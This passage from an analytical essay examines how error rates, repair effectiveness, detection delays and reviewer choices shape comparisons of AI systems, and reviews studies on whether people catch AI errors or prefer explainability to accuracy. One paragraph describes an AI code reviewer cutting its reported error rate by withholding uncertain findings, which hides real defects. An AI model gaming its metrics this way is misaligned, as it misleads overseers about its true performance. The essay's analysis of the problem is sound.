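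Repairs rarely remove a failure mode completely. The *fix effectiveness factor* is the share of the mode's failure rate that a repair removes. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth Analysis* gives a typical average of about 0.70 for government and industrial systems. At that average, a seal that leaked ten times a year before the repair would leak about three times a year afterwards.

Imagine two AI systems. System A makes 10 errors per 1,000 requests. Four causes produce 2 errors each, and the other 2 errors are scattered. System B makes 6 errors per 1,000 requests, but nobody can trace any of them to a cause. A repair that is 70% effective removes 1.4 of a cause's 2 errors. The table shows A's errors per 1,000 requests after its engineers have found and repaired some of the causes.

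| Causes found | If each repair removes 25% | If each repair removes 70% | If each repair removes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| One | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Two | 9.0 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Three | 8.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Four | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

At 70%, A ends up better than B if its engineers find three or four causes, and worse if they find only two. In general, A overtakes B when

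traceable share × share of causes found × effectiveness > 1 − (B's rate ÷ A's rate)

Here the right-hand side is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, and the traceable share is 0.8. Finding three quarters of the causes gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is barely enough.

The 70% figure comes from physical systems, and no comparable average exists for AI. The repairs described earlier varied widely. The automated researchers achieved 23% to 29% on sycophancy, while the harness fix stopped agents' repeated questions altogether. If the figure were 25%, A would never catch up with B, however good its diagnosis.

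The share of causes found also matters. CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre for software and security, describes measuring a product's maturity by the fraction of its initial failure rate from correctable causes that testing has exposed. If A's engineers have found two of the four equal causes, this fraction is 50%. Real causes differ in size, and the big ones tend to show up first. If A's largest cause produced 5 of its 8 traceable errors, finding that one alone would expose 62.5% of the correctable failure rate, and fixing it would bring A down to 6.5 errors.

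Progress usually slows for the same reason. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes a "learning curve property" in programmes that test, analyse and fix, where the average number of failures per hour of testing falls by about the same proportion each time the testing time doubles. If that proportion is 20%, the average falls from 10 to 8 after the first doubling, but needs three doublings, or eight times the testing, to reach about 5. The rate that remains after every planned repair is the *growth potential*, a basic term in the Department of Defense's *MIL HDBK 189C*, and for A it is 4.4.

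While A improves, its users encounter more errors than B's. Suppose each system answers 1,000 requests a day and A's engineers repair one cause every ten days. By day 40, A has made 316 errors and B 240. From then on, A makes 1.6 fewer errors a day than B, so their totals are equal by about day 88. If each repair takes 30 days, A doesn't catch up until about day 263.

This matters for AI because developers replace models quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about ten weeks after Opus 4.6, which is sooner than day 88 in the faster of these two cases. When the shop switches models, a repair to its document store still works, but a repair to the old model's weights may not carry over, and the new weights can contain new causes of error. Being correctable therefore helps most when the causes are outside the model, or when the developer removes them from the process that trains the next model.

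### Errors that nobody can undo

Allspaw makes an exception for data loss, which has a high cost and a share S close to 1 in the harm formula. Treynor and colleagues, who argue against aiming for perfect reliability, make a similar exception for antilock brakes and pacemakers.

Fast correction still helps if an irreversible error would otherwise recur. A Waymo car cannot undo driving past a school bus, but stopping the behaviour after the first few passes in Austin would have spared other children the danger. Fast correction helps little when each cause rarely produces an error. Suppose a defect makes an agent destroy a customer's records about once every 200 days, and engineers repair it a day after the first loss. The chance of a second loss in that day is about 0.5%. Repairing the defect ten times faster would lower that chance to 0.05%, but each such defect would still destroy one customer's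 records. Only having fewer defects or keeping a backup would prevent that loss.

The potential for great harm calls for a stricter threshold for letting an AI system take irreversible actions on its own, but a ban needs some other justification. If wrongly publishing something does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong comment on someone's code, but happens one ten-thousandth as often, the expected loss is the same. The harm from an irreversible action is still finite, and backups, audit logs and compensation all limit it. Some people nevertheless conclude that no error rate could be low enough. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a study of AI systems that review code, made a similar argument but withdrew it when a review exposed the flaw.

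Kwon still opposes letting a measured error rate decide such cases, for different reasons. A rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Kwon cites a test in which a method for keeping errors below a target missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers to new data. A system can also lower its reported rate by reporting fewer findings. If a reviewer makes 100 findings, 5 of them wrong, and then withholds the 20 shakiest, of which 4 are wrong, its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. But it has hidden 16 real defects, which the rate does not count. Kwon also treats final human responsibility as a requirement that no calculation can override.

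The amount of testing needed is another obstacle. Suppose the system's comments are wrong 1% of the time and a publishing error costs 10,000 times as much as a wrong comment. To offset that cost, publishing errors would have to be as rare as one in a million, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million attempts in a row without an error. Kwon's system had no errors in 178 findings, which rules out only rates above roughly 1.7%, and even that assumes the findings are independent, an assumption Kwon rejects. The arithmetic in the argument about costs is correct, but a company will seldom have the evidence to use it. Disk buyers also lacked the evidence they needed to rely on the claim of 120 years.

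An undo function affects S, a different factor. Armando Fox's group added undo to an ordinary mail server so that operators could reverse their own mistakes. He argues that it also helps people learn, because they can try solutions without fear of a permanent disaster. An AI agent gets some of the same benefit if it writes its changes to a draft and lets a person restore the old version, even if it makes just as many errors and their causes take just as long to find.

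### Errors that nobody notices

The delay D includes the time before anyone knows about the error. In the shop, 70 of the 71 days until mitigation passed before the customer complained. Preparing the mitigation ten times faster would have saved less than a day, while noticing the problem in half the time would have saved 35 days.

Candea and colleagues called recovery time easy to verify because they were thinking of crashes. When a chatbot gives wrong answers without any obvious failure, the company may not know when they started, which can lead to the endless arguments Allspaw described over when an incident began.

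If each error does the same harm, frequent obvious errors can do less total harm than rarer silent ones because operators can stop them sooner. A service that makes 10 obvious errors a day makes 20 in all if its operator stops them after 2 days, whereas one that makes 6 silent errors a day makes 420 if nobody notices for 70 days.

Developers can sometimes choose which kind of error their system makes. According to the instructions for a commercial code-review tool, quoted by Kwon, a wrong comment wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, while nobody learns of a correct comment that the tool deletes. The tool therefore keeps uncertain comments. Similarly, the shop could have its chatbot tell customers that it found two different refund periods. This would annoy some customers, but the complaints would arrive in days rather than months.

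AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, can make errors that are hard to notice. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. In one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Anyone reading it later would have no reason to doubt that the examination took place.

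### Errors without a shared cause

Scattered errors have no common cause to repair, so their number depends almost entirely on the system's error rate. If 8 of System A's 10 errors were scattered and only 2 came from a single cause, a repair that removed 70% of those 2 would leave A with 8.6 errors, and B would be the better choice throughout.

A buyer often cannot tell in advance what kind of errors a system makes, and a small trial can be misleading. In Kwon's results, two runs with identical first-round instructions found the planted defect in 15 of 24 attempts and in 20 of 24. An engineer who saw only one run could easily mistake some of this random variation for a defect or for the effect of a repair.

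### One cause, millions of users

Many customers use the same model, so U can be very large. As with Waymo's cars, though, one good repair then corrects every copy.

Backup copies offer little protection if the same cause can make them all fail. Treynor and colleagues calculate that if one copy of some data is available 99.9% of the time, three copies that fail independently would all be unavailable only about one billionth of the time. They warn that real failures are never fully independent. The same problem affects a company that asks three chatbots a question and trusts the majority answer. If each chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong at once only 0.1% of the time. If they all run on the same model and half of each chatbot's errors come from a defect in that model, all three are wrong at once at least 5% of the time.

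Correcting an error within hours may still be too slow. *Availability and Reliability*, an unsigned online guide for engineers, describes the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which took down 8.5 million machines at once. Suppose an AI service gives 100 million answers a day and a new version makes 1% of them bad. If the company releases the version to all users and withdraws it after 12 hours, it gives 500,000 bad answers. If it releases the version to 1% of users and takes two days to notice the problem, it gives 20,000. A gradual release therefore leaves a company more time to correct an error before it affects many users.

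### Repairs that fail

Quick repairs can take longer overall than careful ones if they often fail. Suppose each quick attempt takes 2 days and succeeds 40% of the time, and the team learns immediately whether it worked. A working repair then takes an average of 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 days. If careful attempts take 4 days each and succeed 90% of the time, the average is about 4.4 days. A company can also resume work too early because it believes a failed repair worked, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

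Repairs can also introduce new causes of error. If one repair in five introduces a new defect that engineers must then repair, each original cause leads to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 repairs on average. If half of repairs do, the average is two. A team that hurries could therefore raise N while lowering D.

Brown and Patterson, supporters of Recovery-Oriented Computing, expected recovery itself to fail because recovery software is hard to test and therefore often contains bugs. They recommended testing it regularly on live systems and giving staff realistic drills. Drills also help operators whose systems seldom fail, who would otherwise have little experience when a serious failure comes. Brown and Patterson saw rapid repair as a complement to prevention, for handling the failures that prevention misses.

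### Which error rate?

The comparison of Systems A and B assumed that their error rates were known. In many uses, the rate depends on who counts the errors and which rules they follow.

In the study of medical scribes, Fox and colleagues had an AI model search 565 notes for possible errors. It found 13,678 candidates, and 5,898 seemed important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Only 618 survived, but 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

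The researchers then compared how different reviewers judged the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before signing it.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
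| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes had an error rate of 28% with the strict instruction and 97% with the other, and using a different reviewing model with the strict instruction doubled the rate. Fox and colleagues state that neither figure is the true one. Two clinicians judged 13 candidate errors that the strict panel had rejected despite rating them important, and found all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that the strict count is too low. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, including ones the panel had rejected, so they may have been inclined to agree.

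Other studies have the same problem. In a company's assessment of its own product, cited by Fox and colleagues, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Published audits of scribes report that omissions make up between 54% and 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% in this one. Some of that spread comes from real differences between products, since a single audit found 83% for one and 54% for another.

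Measuring both systems with the same reviewer only partly solves this problem. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates confirmed differed by a factor of 4.5 among the three scribes. Under the lenient one, it differed by a factor of 1.2, and the top two scribes swapped places while the lowest stayed the same. A gap as small as 10 against 6 could therefore shrink or reverse with another reviewer.

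Measuring correction speed has this problem too, because a company needs a rule for deciding that an error exists and that a repair has removed it. A repair that eliminates all the glaring errors may look very effective to a reviewer who counts only those, and modest to one who also counts minor errors. The company can at least keep the reviewer, the instruction and the test cases the same before and after the repair, and publish them, as Fox and colleagues did.

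## Do users catch AI errors, and do they prefer understanding to accuracy?

A company often learns of an error only when a user notices it, as happened with Claude Code and the goblins. Users also influence which systems companies build, because a hospital has little reason to buy a system that its patients refuse. Researchers have tested whether people notice AI errors, and have asked whether they would give up accuracy for a system they can understand.

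Most of these studies test explanations given to users, which makes them weaker evidence about an organisation's power to diagnose and repair errors.

### Two citizens' juries

A *citizens' jury* is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses and discuss a policy question before they vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries held in the UK in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 jurors and lasted five days.

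The jurors compared three invented systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than the expert but explained almost nothing. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted on four uses.

| Decision | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate |
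|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Judging offenders' risk of reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help explain the difference. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and hospitals don't normally explain how they reach a diagnosis. One group said of the kidney decision, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." But a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors thought an offender could use one in rehabilitation.

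Jurors also trusted the idea of accuracy less outside medicine. They doubted that a job has one best candidate, and they expected recruitment and crime data to contain human prejudice. A system that learns from employees chosen by biased managers can score well on accuracy by repeating the managers' choices.

The scenarios differed in their witnesses as well as their settings. The witnesses for the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be assessed by them. The juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 votes went to system B.

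Some jurors did consider repair. A Manchester group objected to System C for strokes because people "can't interrogate the system so can't improve the result". But nobody offered the jurors a system that starts with more errors and improves as engineers remove the causes, so the votes don't show how they would have judged one.

### Why two surveys seem to disagree

A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries' votes on medicine. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) used a *conjoint* survey, in which people choose between invented options that differ in several features, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters without asking directly. Each of 1,027 adults made 12 choices between three hospital AI systems, and could also reject all three.

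The doctor's responsibility for the final decision carried 46.8% of the total weight, explanation 27.3%, and testing for discrimination 14.8%. Performance carried only 6.6%.

These weights depend on which options the researchers included. A feature's weight is roughly the gap between the scores of its best and worst versions, divided by the sum of the gaps for all features. The gap was 1.94 for explanation and 0.59 for performance, where the worst option was a system as good as a doctor and the best was one significantly better. Ploug and colleagues didn't include a system worse than a doctor because they assumed that hospitals would not introduce one. If they had included one and people had scored it 1.5 points below a system as good as a doctor, the gap for performance would have been 2.09, and performance would have outweighed explanation.

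An American survey, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), did include worse systems. It asked 3,000 adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI diagnoses a rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two possible visits. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that people chose it, averaged over the other features.

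| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
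| Approval by the FDA | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Accuracy mattered more than any other feature in this survey. But going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present. The Danish survey covered a similar range of accuracy, and in both surveys people cared more about a doctor's involvement than about extra accuracy within that range.

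The American survey can't show how much explanations matter, because its visits didn't differ in whether the AI explained itself. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), another US experiment, tested how information about a medical AI device affects whether patients intend to use it. The odds that they did rose 73% with regulatory approval, 59% with high rather than low performance, and 47% with a clinician's oversight. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

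Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer's team cites a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although the respondents didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. A doctor who acts on a recommendation may have to justify that decision to a patient or a court.

### A "lethal prejudice"

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should generally resist the preference for understanding over accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his view that, without evidence of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". A less accurate model puts patients at risk, and doctors have long used treatments they don't understand, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain.

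Hatherley and colleagues reply that a diagnosis helps a patient only through what the clinician does with it. Suppose a doctor alone is right 80% of the time, an opaque system 95% and an interpretable one 90%. If the doctor follows the opaque system in a random half of cases and her own judgement in the rest, patients get the right diagnosis 87.5% of the time. If she follows the interpretable system in a random nine cases out of ten, they get it 89% of the time, so the less accurate system helps patients more.

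Clinicians may also want different things from a system. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine themselves. Even if a preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, designers have a reason to accommodate it, because a system can't help if clinicians don't use it.

London's supporters could answer in several ways. If evidence from trials persuaded the doctor to follow the opaque system in 70% of cases, patients would get the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, and the opaque system would again be the better choice. It may be wiser to change doctors' habits than to build a less accurate system to suit them. Some systems also work without a clinician's judgement. Bracic and colleagues mention one, operated by a technician, that diagnoses a diabetic eye disease on its own.

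Explanations can also be wrong. Hatherley and colleagues concede that methods for explaining an opaque model after the fact only approximate what it computes and leave much out. A doctor might then accept a bad recommendation because it came with a plausible explanation.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to preferring simpler models without evidence that patients benefit, and Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accuracy. They still disagree largely about who has to produce the evidence. For any two systems, a trial that gave some doctors one and some the other, then compared their patients' health, would settle the dispute, whereas accuracy scores alone would not.

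The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questions whether doctors have to choose between understanding and accuracy. She argues that interpretable models often perform about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as blood pressure and age. Interpretable models may even become more accurate, because data scientists who understand a model's results can prepare better data for the next version. Her argument concerns developers' ability to find and fix the causes of errors, which most of the debate about patients and doctors leaves out. It applies less to chatbots, because no simple model can do what they do.

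### How many errors experts catch

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts with teaching experience rated twelve teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated the videos alone. Then they saw an AI system's scores and reasons, marked how much they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings.

The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. They warned the experts that the assistant could make mistakes, but didn't mention the planted errors. Each of the 26 errors in the analysis differed from the AI's original score by at least two points, and an expert could check it from the video alone.

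The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, where catching an error meant rating their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. Bigger errors were easier to spot, but the experts caught only 55% even when the planted score was four points off.

These figures could be too high or too low for ordinary use. The experts had already formed their own opinions, which a customer asking about refunds has not. But the experts were judging partly subjective qualities, on which they often disagreed, and a wrong date or price may be easier to recognise.

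The experts changed their ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. Keeping one's rating is often the right response when the AI is wrong, and only 17% of the changes made after a planted error moved towards the wrong score and away from the reference. The experts' reluctance to change their ratings matters more when the AI is right. In one video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation in their first ratings.

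For a company that relies on user reports, false alarms matter as much as misses. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users behave like these experts, they will flag 22 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. Fewer than one in five flagged answers will then be wrong, which helps explain why Anthropic at first could not separate complaints about a fault from ordinary ones.

Users get many chances to notice a systematic error. If ten people each see an error caused by the same defect, and each has an independent 44% chance of catching it, the chance that all ten miss it is only 0.3%. But users who share a gap in their knowledge don't miss errors independently, as the video on cell division shows. Someone who catches an error also has to report it.

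### Changing the form of the help

People may catch more errors if the software doesn't give them a single answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on an imitation social network. They had to choose which provision of German criminal law each post broke, which is hard without legal training.

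A third of the participants worked without AI. For another third, the AI suggested one provision and gave a short reason. For the rest, it listed arguments for and against several provisions and selected none. Everyone with AI help saw two illegal posts, one with correct help and one with a planted error. When the AI listed arguments, the error was that it gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

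| AI help | Correct choices when the AI was right | Correct choices when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the second kind of help raised accuracy by 28 percentage points. When the AI was right, accuracy was 4.7 points lower with the second kind of help, but this difference could be due to chance. The arguments took longer to read, and the median decision time on posts with correct help was 236 seconds instead of 204.

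If the measured rates are accurate, arguments on both sides lead to more correct choices when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time, and a single suggestion leads to more when the AI is right more often than that. A company could therefore choose which to show based on how reliable the AI's answers are, as Sekwenz and colleagues also propose.

The benefit was smallest when the planted suggestion was plainly irrelevant, because people rejected more of those anyway. Plausible near misses did the most harm. The arguments also had no reliable effect on the reasons participants wrote in their reports. Both groups received reasons from the AI, so the experiment can't show whether giving a reason makes a wrong suggestion more persuasive.

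### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which they reject an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results. Hatherley and colleagues report that this is most common among subject experts, people who have seen the algorithm make even a minor mistake, and users who find it opaque.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested a way to make people more willing to use algorithms. People who made forecasts for money could rely on their own judgement or on an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when they could make only small changes, which suggests that they cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

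People accept a system more readily when they can adjust its answers, but their adjustments can also hide the cause of an error. If the kitchen shop's staff checked the chatbot's drafts and changed "60 days" to "30 days" each time, customers would get the right answer and nobody would complain. The shop would have a reason to look for the old page only if the software recorded the changes and someone noticed that staff kept making the same one.
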